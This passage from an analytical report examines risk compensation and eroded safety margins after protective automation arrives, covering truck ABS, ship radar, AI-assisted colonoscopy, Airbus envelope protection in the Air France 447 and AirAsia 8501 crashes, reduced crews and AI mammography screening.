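Training could increase or reduce risk compensation. Employers usually teach staff about new equipment, so professionals are more likely than car owners to know that a protection exists, and people seldom compensate for a change they haven't noticed. But good training also covers the equipment's limits, which should stop people from expecting too much of it.

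### Truck drivers with anti-lock brakes

Truck drivers are the professionals most like motorists, because they choose their speed and following distance from moment to moment. American rules required ABS on new tractors, the front units of articulated trucks, from March 1997. *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010) used the same method as the NHTSA studies of cars.

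As engineers had intended, ABS reduced jackknifes, in which the wheels lock and the truck folds at the joint between tractor and trailer, by 53% in the median of seven states. Yet after allowing for the age of the tractors, Allen estimated that ABS reduced all police-reported crashes by only 3%. NHTSA engineers had predicted almost 9%, so the feedback parameter f would be about −0.7. But that prediction rested on engineers' judgement of 182 vehicles in German crashes and may have been too optimistic. Some of the older tractors also had ABS already, which makes the brakes look less effective than they were.

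In fatal crashes, tractors with ABS ran into the vehicle in front 44% more often than those without. This could be because drivers trusted their brakes and followed more closely, or because the trucks were used on different routes. Allen notes that fleets may use new trucks for long-distance runs and later sell them to owners who drive shorter, local routes. Suppose that for every 100 crashes in the comparison group, trucks have 20 fatal rear-end crashes on highways and 5 on local roads. If half of older trucks' comparison crashes happen on highways, their overall rate is 12.5 per 100. If 80% of newer trucks' comparison crashes happen on highways, their rate is 17 per 100, which is 36% higher without any difference in how people drive.

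Allen considered the 44% figure questionable because it was larger than the increase on any of the four types of road he examined. Those increases averaged 9%. Fast roads still had some increase, but in police-reported crashes of all severities, rear-end collisions fell by 8% in the median state, and among trucks of similar age only Florida had a significant increase. Drivers who went faster on open highways could have had fewer minor collisions and more fatal ones. But nobody measured their speeds or gaps, so this is weak evidence that they took more risk, and it can't show whether they paid less attention.

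### Ships with radar

Radar lets a ship's officers detect other vessels through fog. After the Second World War, it spread through merchant fleets whose rules already required a "moderate speed" in fog. Officers could use it to avoid collisions at that speed or to go faster.

*Human Factors and the Collision Problem* (1969) reports that collisions per day of fog rose about thirtyfold in the fifteen years after radar came into use, and takes this as a sign that many mariners were relying on radar to avoid collisions without slowing down. The rise is too large to dismiss, but a trend over time can't separate the effect of radar from that of growing traffic. Figures given to the British Parliament are weaker evidence of this reliance (Hansard, 1956). They cover 16 collisions in fog in the English Channel and North Sea over two years, counting only those that involved a British ship and at least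 one large vessel. One or both ships had radar in 11 of them, but excessive speed may have been a factor in only two. We can't say whether 11 is a lot without knowing how many ships in those waters had radar.

The standard for excessive speed may also have changed. *Radar Usage and Speed in Fog* describes how one captain concluded in 1950 that radar might justify a more liberal reading of "moderate speed", and how the British navy's regulations came to accept radar as a circumstance to take into account. A motorist who speeds up because of better brakes may break the law, but mariners could go faster in fog and still argue that they were obeying the rules, because their profession was reinterpreting them. A researcher who counted only violations would miss this risk compensation.

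Crews of modern ships seem to respond to fog much as the earlier critics feared. *Relation analysis of ship speed & environmental conditions* (2023) used 47,490 ship transits through two areas off Norway between 2014 and 2021. Ships did not go significantly slower in poor visibility. They did slow down in the open ocean for wind and waves, which radar does not help with, although rough seas also slow a ship physically. The study was meant to find out whether such records could teach autonomous ships to choose a safe speed, but a controller trained on these transits would learn not to slow down for fog.

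For *Safe Vessel Operations*, Dreyer interviewed two fast-ferry captains and six maritime pilots in Norway about how they choose their speed. Full speed was their default. They considered slowing down when visibility fell below about 900 metres, but in open water with no traffic they would keep their speed, because radar let them see in thick fog. Some felt pressure to go faster than they thought safe on passenger vessels, where the timetable left room to slow down only a couple of times a year. They also said that slower is not always safer, because a ship that goes too slowly can lose its steering and drift with the wind. Keeping speed in fog is therefore not always risky.

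Some crews don't watch the radar closely enough, either. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that more than half of the vessels that collided in fog had failed to keep a proper lookout by radar. This figure covers only vessels that collided, so it doesn't measure how common the failing is among all vessels. But a crew that keeps full speed because it has radar reduces its safety margin, and reduces it further if it doesn't watch the screen.

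Of the professions considered here, shipping has the best evidence that operators take more risk when they have a protective device. That evidence is still indirect, because none of the shipping studies compared similar ships with and without radar.

### Doctors with AI detection

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how regular use of such a system affects doctors' ability to detect adenomas without it.

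Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some dates and not on others. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

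Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often doctors in the two countries found at least one growth. The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones for polyps of at least 5 mm, so only figures in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

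| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, even the examinations with AI found no more than doctors had found unaided before AI was introduced. An evaluator who looked only at the period after its introduction would have seen detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and concluded that AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this kind of comparison may explain part of the benefit reported in earlier trials.

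But AI may not have caused the Polish decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work could be responsible (Science Media Centre España, 2025). Hurried doctors find fewer growths, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. She also doubts that statistical adjustment removed every difference between the two groups of patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so any growths the doctors missed were probably mostly less dangerous.

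After the hospitals removed AI, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp showed no significant change from the start. The odds were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher, whereas the Polish odds had fallen by an estimated 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway. However, AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

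The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their polyp detection showed no clear gain or loss once the AI was removed. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI had eroded the doctors' ability, the loss should have lasted for some time after AI was removed. A doctor who had got used to help might instead search less thoroughly while AI was available only on some days, and recover once it was permanently removed. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that doctors had become less motivated, focused and responsible, which describes reduced effort more than lost skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved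 less during colonoscopy with AI. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. If AI did cause the decline, habitual complacency is a more likely explanation than lost skill.

Other results count against skill decay. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on later quality measures, though the study had only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

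### Air traffic control, cockpits and control rooms

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a set minimum distance apart, so they can't openly use a new protection to go below that minimum. A conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are on course to come too close, could still lead them to scan the screen less often or act later. Pilots with a display of nearby traffic might likewise look out of the window less. In a chemical plant or a power-grid control room, operators who trust the alarms and automatic shutdowns might let a reading drift further before stepping in, which would raise the override threshold.

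These predictions are based on the conditions for compensation, and the evidence from roads and ships can't confirm them. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice alone does not cure it, which makes the prediction about monitoring plausible. The review gives no basis for estimating how much margin people in these jobs give up. Researchers could estimate this in a simulator by recording how early controllers who have worked with the alert for months separate two aircraft with it on and with it off.

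### How far the driver findings carry over

The tendency to go faster when better protected probably carries over to professionals who control their own speed, if they or their employers gain from going faster. Evidence from shipping supports this, but evidence from trucks adds little. The values of f measured for cars do not carry over, because they depend on operators' motives and freedom, which vary from job to job. A ferry captain with a timetable and a grid operator with fixed limits, for example, may respond quite differently to equally good equipment.

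Reduced monitoring should carry over to professional operators more widely than speeding, since it saves effort in almost any job and leaves little trace in the records. The evidence for this is moderate at best, consisting mainly of laboratory research, a disputed medical study and a set of ships that had already collided. Reduced monitoring also matters more than speeding for a controller that learns from overrides, because a professional who follows every rule but looks less often will correct the automation less often.

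The colonoscopy studies are a weak test of skill decay because the Polish doctors still performed almost half their examinations without AI. An operator who takes over only when the automation fails does not get that regular practice.

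## What happens when pilots lose flight-envelope protection?

Airline pilots seldom have to prevent stalls themselves, because software called envelope protection stops their commands from taking the aircraft past set limits. Some faults disable this protection and leave the aircraft in a degraded mode, in which the pilots must keep within the limits themselves. One Airbus airliner in 2009 and another in 2014 lost the protection at cruising altitude, stalled and crashed into the sea. Risk compensation is one possible explanation for these accidents, but there are others.

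### Control laws

On a modern Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which use rules called control laws to calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. According to Airbus, normal law, which applies when everything is working, prevents pilots from stalling, flying too fast, pitching or banking too steeply, and overloading the structure.

A wing stalls, and loses much of its lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. In normal law, the computers keep this angle below the stalling point, so the aircraft won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the engines can't keep it level, it will descend under control.

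The table summarises the control laws of the Airbus A330, based on the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. Load factor is lift divided by weight, which people on board feel as g-force.

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets the load factor | Sets the rate of roll | Full |
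| Alternate 1 | Sets the load factor | Sets the rate of roll | Reduced, none against stalling |
| Alternate 2 | Sets the load factor | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Reduced, none against stalling |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | None |

Airbus says that the protections survive any single failure, but that some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. For example, the A330's computers compare three airspeed measurements and reject one that disagrees with the other two. The computers change to alternate 2 law if the remaining two also disagree too much, or if the airspeed in use drops by more than 30 knots in one second. Three sensors that ice up together therefore count as a multiple failure, even though the failures have a single cause.

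In alternate and direct law, pilots have only a stall warning, a voice calling "stall" followed by a cricket-like sound. At high altitude, the margin before this warning sounds is small. An A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that triggers it, and the cockpit displays don't show angle of attack directly.

Boeing's 777 and 787 also have envelope protection, but pilots can override it by using enough force on the controls, which get heavier near a limit. Airbus's design lets a pilot in an emergency pull all the way back without judging where the limit is. Boeing's leaves the final decision to the pilot, who can also feel the limit approaching. Boeing's design might make the loss of protection less disorienting, but testing this would require comparing Airbus and Boeing crews after similar faults.

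### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest. The copilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and the other copilot had 6,547.

At 02:10:05, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft changed to alternate 2 law and began to roll to the right. The pilot flying moved the stick almost fully from side to side and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. In the BEA's simulation, the aircraft would have rolled gradually if he had done nothing, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

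Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. He then told the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed. The left-hand speed display was correct again after about half a minute.

Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and started to fall. When the captain returned, just over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

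The stall warning stopped at about the same time, after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers ignore the angle of attack when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. The warning stayed silent while the flying pilot held the nose up. When he later correctly pushed it down, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted, which may have misled him. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

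BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. In all of them, the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate, and in nine the stall warning sounded. Yet every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope. The crews do not seem to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but they mostly kept a normal cruising attitude or descended. These cases aren't a random sample, because BEA could study only those with enough data, but they show that crews could keep control without the protection and without doing anything exceptional.

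### AirAsia 8501

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), covers an Airbus A320 that crashed on 28 December 2014. The trouble began with a cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement. According to DW (2015), the system had malfunctioned 23 times in the previous year and did so four times on the last flight.

AeroInside's *Indonesia Asia A320 over Java Sea on Dec 28th 2014* explains that a power interruption to a flight computer disconnected the autopilot and changed the control law from normal to alternate. The rudder moved 2 degrees, and the aircraft rolled to as much as 54 degrees. The first officer, who had 2,247 flying hours compared with the captain's 20,537, was at the controls.

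While dealing with the fault, the captain gave "ambiguous commands" and didn't take over the controls, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*. The aircraft climbed to 38,500 feet, rolled 104 degrees to the left and stalled. All 162 people on board died.

In both accidents, a fault disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection at the same moment, but left the aircraft flyable. The less experienced pilot was flying, the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, and the crew did not recover from the stall. The AirAsia captain was in the cockpit throughout, so the Air France captain's absence probably does not fully explain the earlier crash.

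### Did the pilots take more risk because they felt protected?

Before the autopilot disconnected, the Air France copilots were fairly cautious. They warned the cabin crew about turbulence, turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid bad weather, slowed slightly and switched on engine de-icing. They wanted to climb out of the cloud but accepted that the air was too warm. This caution makes it hard to see the later climb to 38,000 feet as a risk the flying pilot chose to take.

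A pilot who had been flying less cautiously because of the protection could also have become more careful after learning it was gone. One of the copilots mentioned alternate law within eleven seconds, but the flying pilot did not return to gentle, level flight. He was startled and had very little time, so this is not a clean test of risk compensation.

The AirAsia fault looks more like Rasmussen's migration. Each safe landing after a malfunction could have made the fault seem less urgent, until 23 malfunctions in a year seemed almost normal. But that would be drift in the airline's maintenance, and nothing in these accounts links it to confidence in envelope protection.

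Accident reports are poor evidence of risk compensation because they cover so few flights. Researchers would learn more by comparing how close pilots of protected and unprotected aircraft fly to storms, or to the aircraft's maximum altitude, on ordinary flights.

### A habit that is safe only in normal law

In normal law, a pilot can respond to almost any loss of height by pulling back and adding thrust, because the computers prevent a stall. The Air France pilot did this when the stall warning sounded, but in alternate law these actions deepened the stall. He may have been following a habit that had always been safe.

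The controls would have made such a habit hard to notice. The stick sets the load factor in alternate law just as it does in normal law, so pulling back feels much the same. During the stall, the computers moved the horizontal tail surface from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. Because of this automatic trimming, the pilot doesn't have to pull harder as the aircraft slows, but it also removes a physical cue that speed is falling. Roll control does differ in alternate 2 law, because the stick moves the roll surfaces directly instead of setting a rate of roll. This may help explain why the pilot flying overcontrolled the roll at first.

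Habit can't fully explain the accident. The pilot at the controls began pulling up immediately, before any continuous stall warning, and he might have had other reasons. BEA reports that pilots learn to see flying too fast as a serious danger, and raising the nose slows an aircraft. For ten seconds of the climb, the guidance bars on his display were also set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, so following them would have meant keeping the nose up.

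Other crews with the same protection behaved differently. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 with iced probes pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, but they pushed the nose down strongly when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. An aircraft can also lose too much speed in a climb when it has no envelope protection to encourage bad habits. In 2004, the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet misused an autopilot mode, and the jet reached 41,000 feet at too low a speed to fly safely and crashed.

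The habit explanation fits the response to the stall warning better than it fits the start of the climb. Researchers could test it in a simulator by giving crews an unexpected stall warning in alternate law and comparing crews used to hard limits with crews used to flying without them.

### Had the pilots lost their manual flying skills?

The pilot flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 34 take-offs and landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes on each, he would have done less than three hours of hand flying, or under 1% of the total. Almost none of it would have been at cruising altitude, where the aircraft responds differently and the margin before a stall is smaller.

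But the copilots may never have learned to fly an A330 well by hand at 35,000 feet, in which case skill decay would not explain their difficulties. BEA's training records list a simulator exercise in alternate law for both copilots, and one on recognising an approaching stall for the flying pilot. Only the captain's records mention exercises at high altitude.

The wider evidence on manual flying is suggestive but thin. For the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers reviewed accidents and normal flights worldwide. Manual handling errors were a factor in more than 60% of the accident reports, but this category is broad and includes wrong flap settings and missed taxiways. Almost every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines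 don't usually measure those skills.

The working group cites a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which found that pilots of more automated aircraft made significantly different manual control inputs from pilots of less automated ones, especially in abnormal situations. Comparing the two groups can't show that either got worse, because their training or experience might have differed from the start.

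Lack of practice also affects manoeuvres that pilots rarely fly. In observations of normal flights, pilots abandoned only 3% of landing approaches that had become unstable. In 98% of the approaches they abandoned, they exceeded some limit as they climbed away, for example by flying too fast for the flap setting. Trainers told the working group that pilots know the standard hand-flown tests so well that passing them may not show underlying skill.

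### Overconfidence and confusion about modes

In about a quarter of the accidents that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed, pilots were overconfident in automated systems, and some were reluctant to intervene. Investigators found that pilots in more than half of the accidents were "out of the control loop" and therefore not ready to take over. These figures cover only accidents, so they don't show how often equally confident pilots fly safely.

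Pilots who are overconfident in the automation let a problem get worse before they override it, as one would expect from the research on trust. Air France 447 was different, because the autopilot had already disconnected and the pilot flying intervened too strongly. Overconfidence might have left him unprepared to take over, but it doesn't explain why he kept pulling back on the stick.

Some pilots told the working group that they preferred to leave difficult situations to the automation because they lacked confidence in their own flying and had few chances to practise. Leaving more flying to the automation would reduce their practice further. Some airlines also require pilots to use automation wherever possible, so even pilots who would rather fly by hand may lose practice.

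Mode confusion may be another cause. Pilots selected the wrong autopilot mode in 27% of the accidents reviewed. But an autopilot mode, such as holding a chosen rate of climb, is different from a control law, so this figure doesn't measure how often pilots forget that they have lost envelope protection.

On Air France 447, at least one pilot knew that the flight control law had changed, but neither copilot seems to have understood that the aircraft could now stall. In 17 similar events that the BEA reviewed, crews noticed the stall warning, but many thought it inconsistent with what was happening. After years of flying an aircraft that doesn't stall, pilots could mistake a real warning for a false one. The Air France crew may therefore have known the name of the mode but not what they needed to do in it.

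### The safety record of protected aircraft

Two accidents can't show whether envelope protection is worth having. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% less common in the latest generation of airliners. Its *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives the same figure for accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond economic repair, and 91% for fatal ones. It compares generation 4, which began with the A320 in 1988 and has envelope protection, with generation 3, which introduced electronic displays and better navigation systems in the 1980s.

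The 91% figure appears to come from comparing accident rates since each generation entered service. Many generation 3 flights took place in the 1980s and 1990s, when flying was more dangerous. Limiting the comparison to the last ten years avoids this problem. In that period, generation 3 had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights and generation 4 had none. At generation 3's rate, 100 million flights would have produced about six accidents, and generation 4 has made more flights than that, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. However, Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 are not counted because both happened before this period.

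Newer aircraft may also belong to airlines with better training or maintenance, or fly more often in countries with stricter regulators. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, give a rough idea of how much such differences matter, because envelope protection should hardly affect them. Generation 4 has 60% fewer fatal excursions. If the same advantages would cut loss-of-control accidents from 100 to 40, and generation 4 had only nine, envelope protection would have prevented the other 31, more than three-quarters of the 40. This estimate is crude, partly because some newer aircraft have systems designed to prevent runway excursions.

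Airbus also leaves out loss-of-control accidents caused mainly by a system failure, which it counts separately, so its figures could miss some accidents in which a fault removed the protection. Generation 4 also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, so the figures can't show whether hard limits are better than limits pilots can override. Even with generous allowances for these problems, envelope protection has probably prevented many more accidents than it has contributed to.

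### A cost that appears only in degraded mode

The evidence for risk compensation in these accidents is weak. They fit better with gaps in pilots' preparation that stay hidden until a fault removes the protection. Pilots who never come close to a stall get no practice in recognising one, and may learn responses that are safe only in normal law. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from one well-documented accident, and the 13 crews who kept control show that most pilots could cope.

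This kind of problem calls for practice without the protection, whereas risk compensation would call for limits on how much risk pilots can choose to take. After Air France 447, BEA made 41 recommendations on subjects including pilot training, simulators and cockpit design. The PARC/CAST group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand and directly test their hand-flying skills. ACT ARC (2017), an FAA advisory committee on airline training, recommended that airlines have procedures for automation that disconnects unexpectedly. Since March 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed and recovering from full stalls. Airbus has developed a system that helps crews manage unreliable airspeed.

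Training may work only if the fault comes as a surprise. All three Air France pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season. Pilots who know which fault is coming can prepare the right response, but the Air France copilots first had to work out what had happened.

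## Do organisations trade the safety gained from automation for output or smaller crews?

When managers see few incidents and staff with time to spare, they may assign more work or cut a post, and so lose a safety gain that operators would have kept.

Suppose two control-room operators deal with 20 alarms an hour, which gives them 6 minutes of attention per alarm. New software then handles half the alarms, leaving 12 minutes for each of the rest. If the company removes one operator, the time per alarm falls back to 6 minutes. The staffing cut cancels the whole gain, so Evans's feedback parameter f, measured in minutes per alarm, is −1, although both operators were as careful as before. If the software later fails, the remaining operator faces all 20 alarms with 3 minutes for each, half of what the pair had before the company bought the software, and no colleague to catch mistakes.

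### From three crew members to two

Until the 1980s, most large airliners carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Computers and electronic displays then took over much of that work. American pilots' unions opposed dropping the engineer, but a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. The Boeing 757 and 767 entered service without an engineer, and a two-pilot version of the 747 followed in 1989.

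Removing the flight engineer seems to have gone well. Fatal accident rates kept falling as two-pilot airliners replaced those with a crew of three. The newer aircraft were better in many other ways, so the trend doesn't prove that the engineer added nothing to safety, but it makes a large loss of safety unlikely. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s, so the task force had a record to examine. Manufacturers also redesigned the cockpit for two people before airlines removed the third, and the two pilots could still check each other.

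### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, would change them only if the new arrangement were at least as safe. It commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace researchers, who interviewed manufacturers, surveyed the industry and ran experiments in two flight simulators. Their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety.

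One reason to keep two pilots is that one may fall ill. In an earlier simulation study, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. A colleague can also see sweating or odd behaviour and ask what is wrong. Cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors are less accurate than a colleague at detecting illness. Software that checks for illogical commands would be slow to detect it in cruise, when even a healthy pilot may enter nothing for a long time.

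A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

After being woken, the second pilot can be groggy for up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or helping to decide for the first 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey and thought it especially unrealistic for a captain. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. The planned solo shift was also 150 minutes, longer than the two hours or so that healthy pilots go between toilet visits.

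The study shows that the case for a smaller crew is incomplete, but its findings don't prove that flying with one pilot in cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the supporting systems, so nobody could estimate how much those systems would help. The simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed, though it had few participants. Pilots also already fly alone during a colleague's toilet break or a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes.

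The expected savings are also small. Rutten and colleagues expected no real economic benefit, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' flying time would stay the same. Airlines would gain more if regulators later extended those limits, so small savings from smaller crews could create pressure to extend them. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body, already describes smaller crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*.

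In January 2025, EASA had postponed its own decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, EASA said that new cockpit technology must first prove its benefit in normal flights with two pilots. This would let regulators measure the safety gain before anyone uses it to justify a smaller crew. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was moving toward specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

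In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), a German news report, also mentions fatal accidents.

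When a regulator allows a smaller crew under certain conditions, it accepts the risk of flights that meet those conditions. If many pilots ignore them, the actual safety margin is smaller than the one the regulator approved. It is still unclear whether flying alone caused the accidents, because answering that would require accident rates for single-pilot flights that followed the rules. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October the FAA was considering another way to certify the jets for one pilot.

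### More aircraft in the same sky

Airliners above 29,000 feet used to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters were less accurate at that height. Better altimeters and autopilots that hold altitude precisely reduced the risk of collision. Aviation authorities used this gain to halve the spacing to 1,000 feet, in Europe in 2002 and in the United States in 2005. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, the number of usable levels rose from 7 to 13.

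The authorities decided in advance on a limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical spacing. Only aircraft with approved equipment may normally use the closer levels, and monitoring agencies check how accurately these aircraft hold their height. The agencies also estimate the collision risk from reported errors. In some regions the estimate has at times exceeded the limit, largely because crews or controllers put aircraft at the wrong level. The people responsible could therefore see problems with the closer spacing before a collision.

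Hollnagel (2023), a safety researcher, lists the 2020 goals for European air traffic as three times the capacity, ten times the safety and half the cost. If traffic tripled, accidents would fall by 70% if each flight became ten times safer, but rise by half if each became only twice as safe. An airport can count extra flights within a day, but accidents are so rare that confirming a tenfold improvement would take years.

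### Fewer readings per mammogram

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace part of this work. The software scored each scan for risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores and one read the rest, with the software's marks to help. Researchers randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to the usual two readings.

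The first results, from about 80,000 women, appeared in 2023. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers found between screenings. These were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

A clinic could therefore use AI to cut its reading workload without a measurable loss of safety, at least for the length of the trial. The trial can't show how carefully a radiologist will read low-risk scans after years of finding almost all of them normal. It also doesn't support the obvious next step of having nobody read those scans.

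### Ships without a third mate

Some shipping companies save money by sailing without a third mate, one of the officers who keep watch on the bridge. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) explains that the remaining crew take on the extra work and get less rest. Crews look for shortcuts and often don't tell staff ashore about them, so the ship appears to managers there to run just as well with one officer fewer.

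Nizar and colleagues give no accident rates for ships with and without a third mate, and they don't link the crew cuts to automation. The practice shows how a company can overlook the drawbacks of a smaller crew, but not how often automation leads to one.

### Going solid

A hospital can also lose its safety margin by filling every bed. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) call this "going solid", nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but once it fills with water, its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control.

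They describe a large American hospital in which a patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One of the patients in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. If the relative was late, surgery could be delayed. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks, and senior managers helped decide on individual beds and operations.

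In a hospital with spare beds, one unit can take patients when another has a surge. Better management and information systems let hospitals run with fewer spare beds, which spreads fixed costs over more patients. But small delays then affect the whole hospital. Some staff also start to protect themselves by exaggerating how ill their patients are to get more nurses, or by saying that a free bed is still being cleaned. These tricks help their own unit but keep the hospital full.

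People can come to treat this as normal. In another case, a surgical team anaesthetised a patient before an intensive-care bed was free, because they were used to one becoming available in time. This time no bed did, and they cancelled the operation.

Cook and Rasmussen cite a "law of stretched systems", which says that organisations use every improvement to do more until they are at full capacity again. They warn that hospitals could use up the safety gained from information technology in this way. The technology also ties units more closely together, so a fault can spread further. Their cases make the warning plausible, but they did not compare full hospitals with less crowded ones or measure how many patients came to harm.

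### Simulating the drift

In 2021, Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram of drift into a computer simulation. Nizar and colleagues, who adapted it for shipping, describe how it works. The simulation places an organisation's way of working, called the operating point, on a vertical scale where higher means safer. There are three boundaries:

- The safety boundary is near the bottom, and an accident happens if the operating point crosses it.
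- The marginal boundary lies above it and marks the lowest level of safety that the organisation accepts.
- The efficiency boundary is at the top. Beyond it, work costs too much money or effort.

Two feedback loops keep the operating point steady. When it nears the marginal boundary, safety pressure pushes it back, and when it nears the efficiency boundary, pressure to save money and effort does the same.

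Two other feedback loops reinforce a change once it has begun. The operating point sometimes dips below the marginal boundary for a while, for example when a crew takes shortcuts on a busy day. If no accident follows, people conclude that the lower level is acceptable and move the boundary down. Safety pressure then weakens, and the operating point sinks. The efficiency boundary moves in the same way. Once an organisation has managed with less money, the smaller budget becomes normal and managers look for further savings.

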